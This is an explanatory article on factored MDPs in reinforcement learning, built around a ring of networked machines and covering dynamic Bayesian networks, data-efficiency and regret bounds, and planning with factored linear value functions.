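# Factored State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning

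## What are factored state and action spaces?

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns what to do by acting and collecting rewards. A problem has a factored state space when each state is made up of several variables, such as a robot's location, its battery charge, and whether it holds a cup. It has a factored action space when each action is a combination of smaller choices. Factoring alone is only a way of writing the problem down, but when each variable depends on only a few others, a short list of local rules can replace a table too large to store, let alone learn from experience.

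### States, actions and values

The standard model of a reinforcement learning problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At each step the agent observes the state x, picks an action a and receives a reward R(x, a). The world then moves to a next state x′ with probability P(x′ | x, a). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

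A policy π is a rule that assigns an action to every state. Its value function V^π(x) is the total reward the agent can expect if it starts in x and follows π, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ^t. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps off counts for about a third of the same reward now. The Q-function Q^π(x, a) is the expected total when the agent takes action a first, whatever π recommends, and follows π from then on. It amounts to looking one step ahead:

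Q^π(x, a) = R(x, a) + γ Σ_x′ P(x′ | x, a) V^π(x′)

To act optimally, an agent needs only the Q-function of the best policy, since it can take the action with the highest Q in each state. But Q and P can be very large, because Q has one entry for every state-action pair and P has one for every combination of state, action and next state.

### State variables and their parents

*Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) describes a robot that fetches coffee and mail. Its world has six state variables, also called factors. The robot's location and the tidiness of the lab take five values each, and four yes-or-no variables record whether mail is waiting, whether the robot has mail, whether someone has asked for coffee, and whether the robot has coffee. Each combination of values is a state, giving 5 × 5 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 400 states. A flat description would number the states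 from 1 to 400, without showing which ones differ only in whether the robot has coffee.

A factored MDP keeps that fact and uses it. Write the state as x = (x₁, …, xₙ). The transition probabilities then split into one term per variable:

P(x′ | x, a) = ∏ᵢ P(xᵢ′ | parents of xᵢ, a)

The parents of a variable are the current variables on which its next value directly depends. A dynamic Bayesian network (DBN) represents these dependencies as a graph with two columns of nodes, one for the variables now and one for the same variables a step later, with an arrow from each parent to each variable it directly influences.

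The formula rests on two separate assumptions. One is that each variable has few parents. If the coffee robot only drives counterclockwise, no variable influences any other, and the model needs 66 table entries, compared with 400 × 400 = 160,000 for the full transition matrix. If the robot also hands over coffee whenever it reaches the office, its location, its coffee and the pending request affect one another, and the count rises to only 118.

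The other assumption is that the next values are independent of each other given the current state. This fails in a variant where the robot sometimes spills its coffee and, whenever it loses coffee while carrying mail, has an even chance of losing the mail too. Even given the full current state, the probability that the robot keeps the mail depends on whether it loses the coffee. To model this, one adds an arrow from the next-step coffee variable to the next-step mail variable, then multiplies the probability for the coffee by the probability for the mail given the coffee. Most definitions, including the formula above, omit such same-step arrows for simplicity.

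A factored MDP normally also has an additive reward, which is a sum of functions that each depend on a few variables. *Near-optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs* (Osband and Van Roy, 2014) gives the most general version in common use. Each transition term and each reward term has its own limited scope, which may include parts of the action as well as state variables. The paper's example is a production line in which only a machine's direct neighbours can influence it over a single time step.

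### A network of four machines

The example that most of the literature shares comes from a 2003 paper by Guestrin, Koller and colleagues, *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs*. A system administrator looks after computers linked in a ring. Each is either working or down. At every step the administrator earns money for each working machine, and may reboot one machine or do nothing. In the four-machine version influence runs one way round the ring, so the parents of machine i are machine i itself and the machine before it. The rules are the same for all four:

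| Machine i now | Machine before it now | Chance i works next step, if not rebooted | Chance i works next step, if rebooted |
|---|---|---|---|
| working | working | 0.95 | 1 |
| working | down | 0.475 | 1 |
| down | working | 0.0475 | 1 |
| down | down | 0.0238 | 1 |

A neighbour that is down halves a machine's chances. Being down itself cuts them to a twentieth.

Suppose machine 1 is down and the other three are working. If the administrator reboots machine 1, the chance that all four work at the next step is 1 × 0.475 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 43%. Machine 2's factor is only 0.475 because it depends on machine 1's current state, before the reboot takes effect. If the administrator does nothing, machine 1's factor is 0.0475 instead of 1, and the chance drops to about 2%. Any transition probability in the system can be found by looking up four factors and multiplying them.

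Four machines have 2⁴ = 16 states, and there are 5 actions (four reboots and doing nothing), which makes 80 state-action pairs. An unstructured model needs a distribution over 16 next states for each pair. Those 16 probabilities sum to one, so 15 of them are free, and the model needs 80 × 15 = 1,200 numbers. The factored model needs eight per machine, or 32 in all, and half of those are 1 because they apply after a reboot.

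| | 4 machines | 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
| States | 16 | 1,073,741,824 |
| Actions | 5 | 31 |
| Free numbers, unstructured model | 1,200 | about 3.6 × 10¹⁹ |
| Table entries, factored model | 32 | 240 |

Part of the saving comes from not storing a separate DBN for each action, which would take 80 entries for four machines and 3,720 for thirty. Koller and Parr, in *Policy Iteration for Factored MDPs* (2000), use a default model of how every variable evolves when no one intervenes, and list for each action the variables whose behaviour it changes. For example, rebooting machine 3 changes only the rule for machine 3.

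The rest of the saving comes from the short list of parents. If every one of the thirty machines could directly bring down every other, each machine's table would need two rows for each of the 2³⁰ states, one with a reboot and one without, and the total would be about 64 billion entries. That is far below 10¹⁹ but still impractical. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes an intermediate case called weak coupling, in which each variable depends strongly on a few parents and only weakly on the rest. The modeller drops the weak dependencies and accepts a small error in the transition probabilities.

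A table can also be made smaller when many of its rows are the same. When the coffee robot tries to deliver, the pending request has three parents and its table has 20 rows, but only three cases differ. If the robot has coffee and is in the office, the delivery clears the request with probability 0.95. Otherwise, an existing request stays, and if there was none, a new one arrives with probability 0.2.

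### Actions with parts

The administrator's action is a single choice from a list. In many problems, an action consists of several sub-actions, and a full combination of them is called a joint action. Tang, Makar and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Factored Action Spaces for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, consider drug combinations. Three drugs that a doctor may each give or withhold make 8 joint actions, and ten make 1,024. In their work, the patient's state need not split into variables. They note that the older literature on factored MDPs dealt almost entirely with states, so readers can't tell from the word "factored" in a paper's title which of the two spaces has structure.

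The parts of a composite action are not necessarily independent. In *Revisiting Action Factorization for Complex Action Spaces*, Flavin and Sen (2026) use the example of a video-game character. The value of stepping out of danger may have nothing to do with where the character is aiming, but the value of firing depends heavily on it. They built a small test environment, Hybrid-Shoot, that can be switched between dependent and independent modes. In the dependent mode, a shot counts only if one sub-action has selected the target and other sub-actions have placed the aim close enough to it. In the independent mode, the agent can hit a target it has not selected. Both modes have a factored action space, but an agent can sensibly choose the parts separately only in the independent mode.

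Flavin and Sen also point out that a team of cooperating agents that all see the full state is mathematically one agent with a composite action, so much of what researchers know about sub-actions comes from multi-agent learning.

### Three grades of structure

People use "factored" for at least three situations, which support very different conclusions. Lee, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Q-function Decomposition with Intervention Semantics for Factored Action Spaces*, distinguish fully separable MDPs, MDPs with separable effects, and non-separable MDPs. Non-separable MDPs can still have sparse dependence, the property that makes the description of the ring of machines so compact. Small changes to that ring produce all three types.

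A problem is **fully separable** when the state space and the action space are both products, the transition probability is a product of terms P_d(s_d′ | s_d, a_d), and the reward is a sum of terms r_d(s_d, a_d). The machine example becomes fully separable if we remove the cables between the machines and give each machine its own operator, reboot switch and pay. The diagram then splits into four strips with no arrows between them, and each machine's next status and reward depend only on its own status and switch.

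This grade supports the strongest claim. Tang and colleagues prove that when each operator's policy depends only on that operator's own machine, the Q-function of the whole system is the sum of the Q-functions of its parts (a linear Q-decomposition). One can then solve four problems with two states and two actions each, instead of one joint problem with 16 states and 16 joint actions. The best joint action combines each operator's individual best action.

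The example has **separable effects** when the cables are back and the four switches remain. Each switch still acts directly on only one machine, but arrows now run between machines, so rebooting machine 1 affects machine 2 one step later. Lee and colleagues define this grade by a partition in which each group of sub-actions directly sets its own, non-overlapping group of next-step variables. There may also be variables that no sub-action sets. The dynamics and the rewards may still link the groups in other ways.

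The transitions still factor by sub-action, but additivity no longer holds. A learner can work out what each of the four switches does without trying all 16 settings. Lee and colleagues also give a planning method that improves one sub-action's policy at a time while the others stay fixed. It always stops, but in general at a local optimum, a joint policy that can't be improved by changing only one sub-action's policy. It reaches the best policy if the Q-function is monotonic, meaning that a change that looks better for one part is always better for the whole.

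A shared reward can prevent the value function from being a sum of per-agent terms, even when the dynamics separate completely. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Reward* (2026) studies agents that each move according to their own transition probabilities and collect one global reward that depends on all of them. Suppose either of two robots can put out a fire, and the reward is 1 if at least one goes. Sending neither is worth 0 and sending either one alone is worth 1, so any sum over the two robots must value sending both at 2, although the true value is 1.

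**Sparse dependence** occurs in the original problem, where the cables are in place and one administrator can reboot one machine per step. Each machine still has only two parents, but the four reboot choices are no longer independent, because rebooting machine 1 rules out rebooting machine 2 in the same step. Even without the cables, this version would not be separable, because the machines would still share one reboot per step.

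Sparse dependence makes the model small, so a learner that knows the parents should need less data. The value function may still be complex. A failure of machine 1 puts machine 2 at risk at the next step, machine 3 after that and then machine 4, so the long-run value of machine 1's status involves the whole ring. Koller and Parr warn that this is the usual outcome. Planning can also be hard. Osband and Van Roy note that finding the best policy can take exponentially long in the general case, even when the factored MDP has a short description.

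The grades do not always imply one another. Fluids and vasopressors, the two treatments in the sepsis data that Lee and colleagues use, can both raise blood pressure. A model in which blood pressure has only those two sub-actions and its own last value as parents is sparse, but the effects are not separable. Conversely, a model with separable effects can have any number of current variables influencing each next one. Tang and colleagues use "fully factored MDP" for four disconnected machines, while Guestrin and colleagues use "factored MDP" for the connected ring, so it is easy to apply a result proved for the first to the second by mistake.

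### Where the idea came from

Papers on factored MDPs usually trace the network diagram to Dean and Kanazawa (1989), who wanted a probabilistic way to reason about what causes change and how long things stay the same when nothing disturbs them, in *A Model for Reasoning About Persistence and Causation*. Boutilier, Dearden and Goldszmidt applied it to MDPs in *Exploiting Structure in Policy Construction* (1995). Their algorithm, structured policy iteration, constructs optimal policies without listing every state. Guestrin and colleagues credit this line of work with the first proposal to represent a large MDP by a factored model, and they later computed approximate solutions for problems with more than 10⁴⁰ states. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2025) still introduce the subject with Guestrin and colleagues' network of machines in *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs*.

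All of this assumes that the variables and their parents are known, as they are in the administrator's network, where anyone can read them off the cabling. A learner still has to estimate the probabilities, and the drop from 1,200 numbers to 32 does not by itself determine how much less experience that takes. For planning, one also needs to know how much of the structure carries over to the value function, and what an agent loses by acting as though all of it did. Many problems have no obvious variables, so one also needs to know when it is safe to merge states that look different (state abstraction), and when the merged problem really splits into independent parts. If nobody supplies the variables, the agent has to find them from raw observations, and it may find ones that predict well but mean nothing to the people who have to check its decisions.

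## How much data does the structure save?

How much a learner has to observe before its table entries are accurate depends on how often it can reuse a single observation.

### One step informs many states

Reboots always work, so we can ignore them and consider only the case where the administrator watches. Each machine then has a four-row table, with one row for each combination of its own status and the previous machine's status.

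A learner without the structure records each observation under the full state. If it sees what follows when machine 1 is down and the rest are working, it learns about only one of the 16 states. A learner that knows each machine's parents records the same observation four times, once per machine. Machine 4's result goes into the row for "working, with the machine before it working", which applies in 4 of the 16 states. In a ring of thirty machines, that row would apply in about 268 million states.

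In fact, four well-chosen states are enough to learn the whole ring: all machines working, all down, only the odd-numbered ones working, and only the even-numbered ones working. Between them, they put every machine in each of its four situations. With thirty machines the same four states will do, out of a billion. (The number of machines has to be even.)

### From table errors to value errors

How many observations does each row need? Osband and Van Roy rely on a standard bound for a single row. If a variable has K possible next values and the learner has seen the row n times, then with probability at least 1 − δ

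‖P̂ᵢ − Pᵢ‖₁ ≤ √( 2 (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n )

The left side is the L1 error, the sum of the absolute differences between estimated and true probabilities over all K outcomes. Halving it takes four times the data. K is 2 for a single machine, but an unstructured learner treats the whole next state as one outcome, so its K is 16 for four machines and about a billion for thirty.

Osband and Van Roy then show that the error in the joint transition distribution is at most the sum of the errors for the separate variables. Take two variables with true distributions p and q and estimates p̃ and q̃. The proof uses the identity pq − p̃q̃ = q(p − p̃) + p̃(q − q̃). When we sum absolute values over all outcomes, q and p̃ each add up to 1, so the joint error is at most the error in p plus the error in q. For example, if a learner estimates every machine's chance of staying up as 0.94 instead of 0.95, each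 row is off by 0.02, and the joint distribution for four machines is off by at most 0.08. When all four are working, the exact error is 0.068.

These two facts give a rough data requirement. Suppose the learner can set the unattended ring to any state it likes, and wants every transition distribution correct to within 0.1, with 95% confidence overall. The bounds then ask for this many observations:

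| Machines | Without the structure | With known parents |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 54,000 | 92,000 |
| 8 | 9.5 million | 400,000 |
| 30 | 1.6 × 10²⁰ | 6.6 million |

By this count, the structure saves no data with four machines. Errors add, so each table has to be four times as accurate, which takes sixteen times as much data per row, and a ring with only 16 states is too small for the structure to make up the difference elsewhere. This result is partly due to the worst-case sum, which overstates the true error. With eight or more machines, the overstatement hardly matters.

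The last step is the simulation argument, which turns an error in the model into an error in value. Fix a policy, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1, so that no value exceeds 1/(1 − γ). Compare the policy's value in the true problem with its value in the learned one. Looking one step ahead, the two can differ because the next-state probabilities differ, which contributes at most γ × ε/2 × 1/(1 − γ) for a transition error of ε. They can also differ because the values of the next states differ, which contributes at most γ times the largest gap. Solving for the gap gives

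gap ≤ γ ε / (2 (1 − γ)²)

An agent that plans in the learned model falls short of the best policy's value by at most twice this amount, because the model's value estimates may be too high for the policy the agent picks and too low for the best one.

The squared term greatly increases the amount of data needed. At γ = 0.9, a transition error of 0.1 allows a value gap of 4.5, when values can't exceed 10. Reducing the gap to 0.1 requires a transition error 45 times smaller, which takes about 2,000 times as much data. In this analysis, the data requirement grows with the fourth power of 1/(1 − γ). More careful analyses reduce this to the third power for both structured and unstructured problems.

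### Agents that have to get there themselves

A real administrator can't set the network to any state at will. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs* (Kearns and Koller, 1999) extends an algorithm called E³ ("Explicit Explore or Exploit") to this case. The agent counts visits to each table entry and treats an entry as known once its count passes a threshold. Whenever the agent is in a state that involves an unknown entry, it acts to fill that entry in. The factored model has relatively few entries, so this can't go on for long.

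The hard case is a state where every relevant entry is known but entries elsewhere are still unknown. The agent then builds a pessimistic copy of its model, in which any unknown transition sends the variable concerned to an extra value, w. The variable stays at w forever, and the total reward is never positive from then on. Because w is only an extra value of an existing variable, the copy is still a factored MDP, so a factored planner can work on it. The agent plans twice, once to maximize reward and once to maximize the chance of reaching w. Kearns and Koller prove that either the first plan is close to optimal, or the second has a reasonable chance of hitting an unknown entry within T steps.

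With high probability, the algorithm comes within ε of the optimal return after a number of actions that is polynomial in the number of table entries, T and 1/ε. The polynomial has a high degree. In the proof sketch, the required number of visits per entry grows with the eighth power of T and the fourth power of 1/ε.

T can also be very large. For long-run average reward, T is the mixing time, which is how long it takes under the best policy for the starting state to stop mattering. Kearns and Koller cite the Ising model from physics, in which no variable has more than four parents but the mixing time can still be exponential in the number of variables. Their upper bound on the mixing time grows exponentially with the size of the largest group of variables that all influence one another. In two real networks they checked, with ten and eight variables, the largest group had three or four.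 The machines in the ring form a single loop, so they all belong to one group and the bound is exponential in the number of machines.

### Regret bounds

Later work mostly measures regret, the total reward an agent loses over T steps compared with the best policy. If regret grows like √T, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. Osband and Van Roy start from the known result that any algorithm that has to work on every MDP with S states and A actions will have regret of order √(SAT) on some of them. With thirty machines and 31 actions, such an algorithm needs tens of billions of steps before good performance is guaranteed.

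They analyse two algorithms that get round this limit when the graph is known. Both work in episodes. UCRL-Factored keeps a range of plausible values around each local table and follows the best policy for the most favourable model in that range. PSRL, or posterior sampling, draws one model at random from its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that. Suppose there are m variables with K values each, each table depends on ζ components, and an episode lasts τ steps. Each table then has J = K^ζ rows, and PSRL's expected regret is at most

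15 m τ √( J K T log(2mJT) )

UCRL-Factored has the same bound except for a slightly larger logarithm, and its bound holds with high probability for any such MDP. The number of states doesn't appear in either bound.

The general versions of the two bounds differ more. UCRL-Factored's regret scales with the diameter D, the expected number of steps between the two states hardest to travel between. PSRL's scales with the span, the largest difference in optimal value between any two states. In factored problems, the diameter can be far larger than the span. Thirty independent coin flips have a diameter of about a billion, because a particular combination takes about that many steps to appear, even if the combination doesn't affect the reward and so adds nothing to the span.

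Xu and Tewari (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs*, obtained a bound of the same order for problems that never reset. Both bounds include an extra factor that depends on the number of values each variable can take. Tian, Qian and Sra (2020), in *Towards Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored Markov Decision Processes*, removed it. The difficulty was in designing the exploration bonus, the value an optimistic algorithm adds to poorly explored actions. In an unstructured problem, the bonus only has to cover the error in the expected value of the next state, not the error in the whole distribution. Tian and colleagues found that they could not simply add up such a bonus for each variable, because the inequality this requires fails even for two variables with two values each. They therefore added a further bonus for every pair of variables. These bonuses are large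 early on, when they steer exploration, and shrink so fast that they barely change the final bound.

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL* (Chen et al., 2020) then improved the dependence on the number of variables. In the table, Xᵢ is the number of rows in variable i's table (including the relevant parts of the action), Sᵢ is the number of values that variable can take, and H is the episode length. The table omits logarithms and the terms for learning rewards.

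| Result | Regret |
|---|---|
| Unstructured problem, best possible | √(H S A T) |
| Osband and Van Roy (UCRL-Factored); Xu and Tewari | Σᵢ D √(Sᵢ Xᵢ T) |
| Tian and colleagues, F-UCBVI | Σᵢ H √(Xᵢ T) |
| Tian and colleagues, F-EULER | Σᵢ √(H Xᵢ T) |
| Chen and colleagues, n tables of at most X rows | √(n H X T) |

Tian and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do better than order √(H X T), where X is the size of the largest table, if every variable has at least three values and depends on itself and on some part of the action. They could not find one lower bound that covers every graph, because in some graphs actions don't affect the transitions at all, and then not knowing the transitions doesn't hurt the agent's performance.

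### How the saving disappears

Each additional yes-or-no parent doubles the size of the transition table. The comparison uses the F-EULER bound to show the effect on a network of thirty machines. The last column is the number of steps required by the unstructured bound divided by the number required by the factored bound, for the same average loss and the same actions.

| Parents per machine (including itself) | Parent combinations per table | Unstructured steps ÷ factored steps |
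|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 298,000 |
| 5 | 32 | 37,000 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,165 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 36 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 1.1 |
| 30 | about 1 billion | 0.001 |

So the bound no longer guarantees a saving at about twenty parents out of thirty. The values below 1 come from adding up thirty separate error terms. They don't mean that knowing the structure hurts, since a learner can always ignore it. With the bound by Chen and colleagues, the break-even point moves to about twenty-five parents, and the saving still halves with each added parent.

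A single variable with many parents can have the same effect. Suppose 29 machines have two parents each and one monitoring server depends on all 30, including itself. The server's table then has about a billion rows, and its term dominates the sum.

### Guarantees for a cautious agent

The robust approach of Schnitzer and colleagues gives an operator a performance guarantee for a particular policy, which low regret does not. From the data, they compute a confidence interval for every probability in every local table, then plan against the worst model that fits the intervals. With a confidence that the user sets in advance, the policy does at least as well in the real system as in that worst model, however little data was used.

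Factoring tightens the lower bound in two ways. Each row collects more observations, and the total allowance for error is split among fewer probabilities, so each interval can be narrower. Combining the intervals is difficult because the set of all products of plausible tables is not convex, and searching it for the worst case is hard in general. One method that needs little computation adds up the error radii, as in the derivation above. Schnitzer and colleagues instead replace each product of two probabilities with four linear inequalities (a McCormick relaxation) and solve a linear program. Their values matched those from exact enumeration on the seven domains where they compared the two.

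They then let an unstructured robust learner process a million trajectories, and measured how many the factored learners needed to reach the same guarantee, at 99.99% confidence:

| Domain | Unstructured | Factored, radii added | Factored, McCormick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft avoidance | 1,000,000 | 300,000 | 60,000 |
| Stock trading | 1,000,000 | 550,000 | 70,000 |
| Frozen lake, two agents | 1,000,000 | 120,000 | 16,000 |
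| System administrator | 1,000,000 | 750,000 | 13,000 |
| Drone delivery | 1,000,000 | 9,600 | 1,300 |

In the administrator's network, knowing the structure and adding the radii saves only a quarter of the data. Nearly all of the gain comes from treating the errors more carefully, though the two factored methods also build their uncertainty sets differently, so the relaxation doesn't account for all of it. The drone result looks the most impressive, but it guarantees only a 7% chance of safe delivery, the most the unstructured learner could certify after a million trajectories. Apart from the administrator's network, every domain in the table has just two factors, such as two aircraft or two market sectors, so the savings there come from splitting a problem in half.

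### Structure that holds only approximately

Dropping weak dependencies can introduce error in the Q-function, which Lu, Shi and colleagues (2024) bound in *Overcoming the Curse of Dimensionality in Reinforcement Learning Through Approximate Factorization*. The bound is ε + γΔ_P/(1 − γ)² + Δ_R/(1 − γ), where Δ_P and Δ_R measure the error in the factored transitions and rewards. It also holds when the next values of the state variables are correlated given the present state. More data reduces ε but not the other two terms.

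They also save data by letting tables share queries, as the four states did for the ring. Their general method groups variables whose parents don't overlap and samples each group together. On the ring, the odd-numbered machines form one group and the even-numbered machines form the other, so covering all thirty machines once takes eight queries instead of 120.

Lu and colleagues define Δ_P as the largest error in the probability of any single next state, but the simulation argument needs the sum of the errors over all next states, which can be far larger in large problems. Suppose 29 machines flip fair coins at every step, machine 1 copies the last status of machine 2, and the reward is 1 whenever machine 1 works. Now drop the link from machine 2 to machine 1. No next state had a probability above 2 × 10⁻⁹ before the change, so Δ_P is at most that, and at γ = 0.9 the bound allows a lasting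 error of about 2 × 10⁻⁷. But the true values of "machine 2 working" and "machine 2 down" differ by 0.9, and the factored model gives both the same value, so it must be wrong by at least 0.45 on one of them. The theorem therefore can't be right as written. If Δ_P is replaced with the summed error, the ordinary simulation argument gives a bound of the same shape, but the terms for a wrong factorization will be much larger.

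The trade-off shows up in their experiments. On random problems with four variables of five values each, splitting the model into four parts gave the lowest error when data was scarce, but the error then levelled off. Two parts did best with a moderate amount of data, and the unsplit model did best with plenty. They also tested factorization on a battery at a wind farm, where the state consists of wind output, electricity price and charge. Their factorization ignores the weak effect of wind on price. Trained on 60,000 data points, about a year's worth, the factored learner had 19.3% lower penalty costs than the same kind of learner without the split.

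### What the bounds take for granted

Nearly all these results assume that the agent is given the variables. Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris (2025) point out in *From Pixels to Factors* that this rules out an agent that sees only images. Most results also assume that the graph is given. Rosenberg and Mansour (2020) drop that assumption in *Oracle-Efficient Regret Minimization in Factored MDPs with Unknown Structure*, but their regret bound has an extra factor for the number of possible parent sets, which is 435 for two parents out of thirty. Osband and Van Roy also assume that the agent sees each component of the reward separately, so the administrator must know how much each machine earned.

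The largest omission is the computation that planning requires. Kearns and Koller count each call to a planner as one unit of computation, however long it takes. Osband and Van Roy assume a planner that returns a nearly optimal policy on request. Tian and colleagues specify their planner, but it goes through every pair of states, which for thirty machines takes more than 10¹⁹ operations for each step of an episode. An administrator could therefore have enough data to act well but no practical way to compute a good policy. *Polynomial Time Reinforcement Learning in Factored State MDPs with Linear Value Functions* (Deng, Devic and Juba, 2021) gives an algorithm that needs no such planner and runs in polynomial time, provided the value function is a weighted sum of suitable local functions.

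## If the dynamics factor, does the value function factor too?

The value function usually doesn't factor exactly, but a factored approximation is often close enough to plan with. Most of the learning results so far assume a planner is available. A planner has to work with the value function, which may need a separate number for every state even when a few small tables describe the dynamics.

### How influence spreads

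A failure in the ring can reach one more machine at each step, so a machine's status k steps ahead depends on its own current status and that of the k machines upstream of it. The value function adds up rewards over all future steps, so it depends on the status of every machine.

That would do no harm if each machine contributed a separate term, because thirty terms are easy to store, but the effects don't add up that way. When the machine before it is down, a working machine's chance of working at the next step falls by 0.475, while the chance for a machine that is already down falls by only 0.024. The harm from one failure therefore depends on which other machines are down, and it depends on more of them as we look further ahead.

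Exact values for the ring of four show the size of this effect. Suppose each working machine earns 1 per step, γ is 0.9 and nobody reboots anything:

| Machines working now | Value |
|---|---|
| none | 1.6 |
| one | 3.4 |
| two, opposite each other | 5.3 |
| two, next to each other | 6.5 |
| three | 10.5 |
| all four | 21.3 |

If the value function were a sum of four single-machine terms, the value of "all working" plus the value of "all down" would equal the value of "only 1 and 3 working" plus the value of "only 2 and 4 working". This is because each pair of states has every machine working once and down once. The actual totals are 22.9 and 10.5, so any such sum must be off by at least 3.1 in at least one of those four states. Adding a term for each pair of neighbours cuts the worst error to about 1.4.

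Koller and Parr (1999), in *Computing Factored Value Functions for Policies in Structured MDPs*, accept that the value function loses the structure of the dynamics, but argue that in many problems it is "nearly additive". They mean that a sum of functions, each of a few variables, approximates it closely. The unattended ring is a hard test of this claim because a machine that goes down almost never recovers, whereas an administrator who reboots machines will often stop a failure before it spreads.

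Influence also weakens as it travels. If machine 1 is down and the rest are working, machine 2's chance of working after one step is 0.48 lower than it would otherwise be. Machine 3's chance after two steps is 0.21 lower, and machine 4's after three steps is 0.09 lower.

*Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems* (2019) bases a learning method on this kind of decay. Each machine has its own operator and its own Q-function, which counts only that machine's rewards. A machine more than κ places upstream can't affect those rewards until κ + 1 steps have passed. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discounted rewards from then on total at most γ^(κ+1)/(1 − γ). An operator can therefore use a truncated Q-function, which ignores all machines beyond distance κ, with an error no larger than this bound.

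*Causality Meets Locality* (2025) states that this decay holds generally in discounted problems. *Scalable spectral representations for multi-agent reinforcement learning in network MDPs* (2024) states that it requires each agent to choose its action using only its own state and its neighbours' states. The single administrator doesn't meet this condition, because choosing one machine to reboot at each step links distant machines within that step.

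The guarantee is also weak on its own. At γ = 0.9, one machine's discounted rewards add up to at most 10, and bringing the error below 1 means keeping 21 upstream machines, which requires a table of about four million machine configurations. The bound uses only the discount factor, but influence in the ring fades much faster than that factor implies. Without discounting, the bound gives no guarantee, and *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (2026) needs an extra condition to get any decay. *Global Convergence of Localized Policy Iteration in Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) assumes a slower, polynomial decay and uses it to bound how much worse a team does than the best centralised policy when each agent sees only its neighbourhood.

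### Planning with a sum of local functions

A factored linear value function has the form

V(x) = w₀ + Σⱼ wⱼ hⱼ(x)

where each basis function hⱼ depends on a few variables. A person chooses the basis functions, and the planner finds the weights. The simplest choice for the ring is one function per machine that equals 1 when the machine works and 0 when it is down. Thirty machines then need 31 weights instead of a billion values.

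This form suits factored dynamics because it stays small when the planner looks one step ahead. The expected next value of machine i's basis function is the probability that machine i works at the next step, which depends only on that machine's parents. So the expected next value of the whole network is a weighted sum of thirty small functions, and the planner never has to sum over a billion next states.

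To find the weights, Guestrin and colleagues start from a linear program, which minimises a weighted sum of unknowns subject to a list of linear inequalities. The exact version has one unknown V(x) per state and one inequality for every state and action:

V(x) ≥ R(x, a) + γ Σ_x′ P(x′ | x, a) V(x′)

Any V that satisfies all of these inequalities is at least as high as the optimal value function in every state, so the lowest such V is the optimal value function. Replacing V with the factored sum leaves only the weights as unknowns, but the number of inequalities stays the same, at 80 for four machines and 33 billion for thirty.

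They shorten this list with variable elimination, a technique from probabilistic inference. For a given action, the inequality holds in every state exactly when the maximum over all states of its right side minus its left side is at most zero. That difference is a sum of functions that each depend on only a few variables, so they can maximise it one variable at a time.

### Three machines in a line

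Take three machines in a line, where machine 1 influences machine 2 and machine 2 influences machine 3. Machine 1 has no machine before it, so it behaves as if a working one were there. The action is to do nothing, and the candidate value function gives each working machine a weight of 5, plus the constant w₀. Each machine then contributes its reward, plus 0.9 × 5 times its chance of working next, minus the 5 it counts for now if it is working:

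| Machine | Machine before it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| working | working | 0.275 |
| working | down | −1.863 |
| down | working | 0.214 |
| down | down | 0.107 |

The constant contributes 0.9w₀ − w₀, which is −0.1w₀.

We start with machine 3, which appears only alongside machine 2. If machine 2 works, the larger value is 0.275, which occurs when machine 3 works. If machine 2 is down, the larger value is 0.107, which occurs when machine 3 is down. We call these two values e₃(working) and e₃(down), and we no longer need to consider machine 3.

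We next maximize over machine 2's state. If machine 1 works, the sums are 0.275 + 0.275 = 0.550 with machine 2 working and 0.214 + 0.107 = 0.321 with it down, so e₂(working) is 0.550. If machine 1 is down, the sums are −1.863 + 0.275 = −1.588 with machine 2 working and 0.107 + 0.107 = 0.214 with it down, so e₂(down) is 0.214.

That leaves machine 1, with 0.275 + 0.550 = 0.825 if it works and 0.214 + 0.214 = 0.428 if it is down. The maximum is 0.825, so the inequalities for all eight states hold exactly when 0.1w₀ ≥ 0.825, that is, when w₀ ≥ 8.25.

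In the linear program the weights are unknown, so the planner can't compute these maxima in advance. Guestrin and colleagues instead make e₃ and e₂ extra unknowns, and require each one to be at least as large as every option it summarises. If machine 3 has weight w₃, this gives four inequalities:

e₃(working) ≥ 1 − 0.145w₃
e₃(working) ≥ 0.043w₃
e₃(down) ≥ 1 − 0.573w₃
e₃(down) ≥ 0.021w₃

Machine 2 adds four more inequalities and machine 1 adds two, which makes ten. Listing the states takes only eight, so with three machines the trick makes the program longer. But each further machine adds only four inequalities with the trick, whereas it doubles the number when the states are listed. For thirty machines in a line, the trick needs 118 inequalities and listing the states needs about a billion. Guestrin and colleagues prove that the two lists allow exactly the same weights, so all of the error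 in the result comes from forcing the value function to be a sum.

Their own example, the ring of four machines with all five actions, shows the same crossover. The decomposed program has 204 constraints and the explicit one has 80, but as machines are added, the decomposed program grows quadratically and the explicit one exponentially.

How much computation variable elimination saves depends on the shape of the network. Eliminating a variable creates a new function of every variable that shared a term with it. That is one other machine in a line, two in a ring, and possibly nearly all of them in a densely connected network, where the new table can be comparable in size to the state space. The computation grows exponentially with the number of variables in the largest such table (roughly the induced width of the network), which depends on the order of elimination. Finding the best order is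 NP-hard, and some networks have no good order, but Guestrin and colleagues point to heuristics that work well on many practical problems.

The same method works for composite actions. In *Multiagent Planning with Factored MDPs*, Guestrin, Koller and Parr maximise over sub-actions as well as state variables, so the linear program never lists the joint actions. The agents use elimination again when they act. Suppose agent 4's choice affects only terms that it shares with agents 2 and 3. Agent 4 works out its best reply to each combination of their actions and passes on the value of each reply. The other agents do the same in turn until the last one chooses its action. The rest then choose their best replies in reverse order, given the choices already made.

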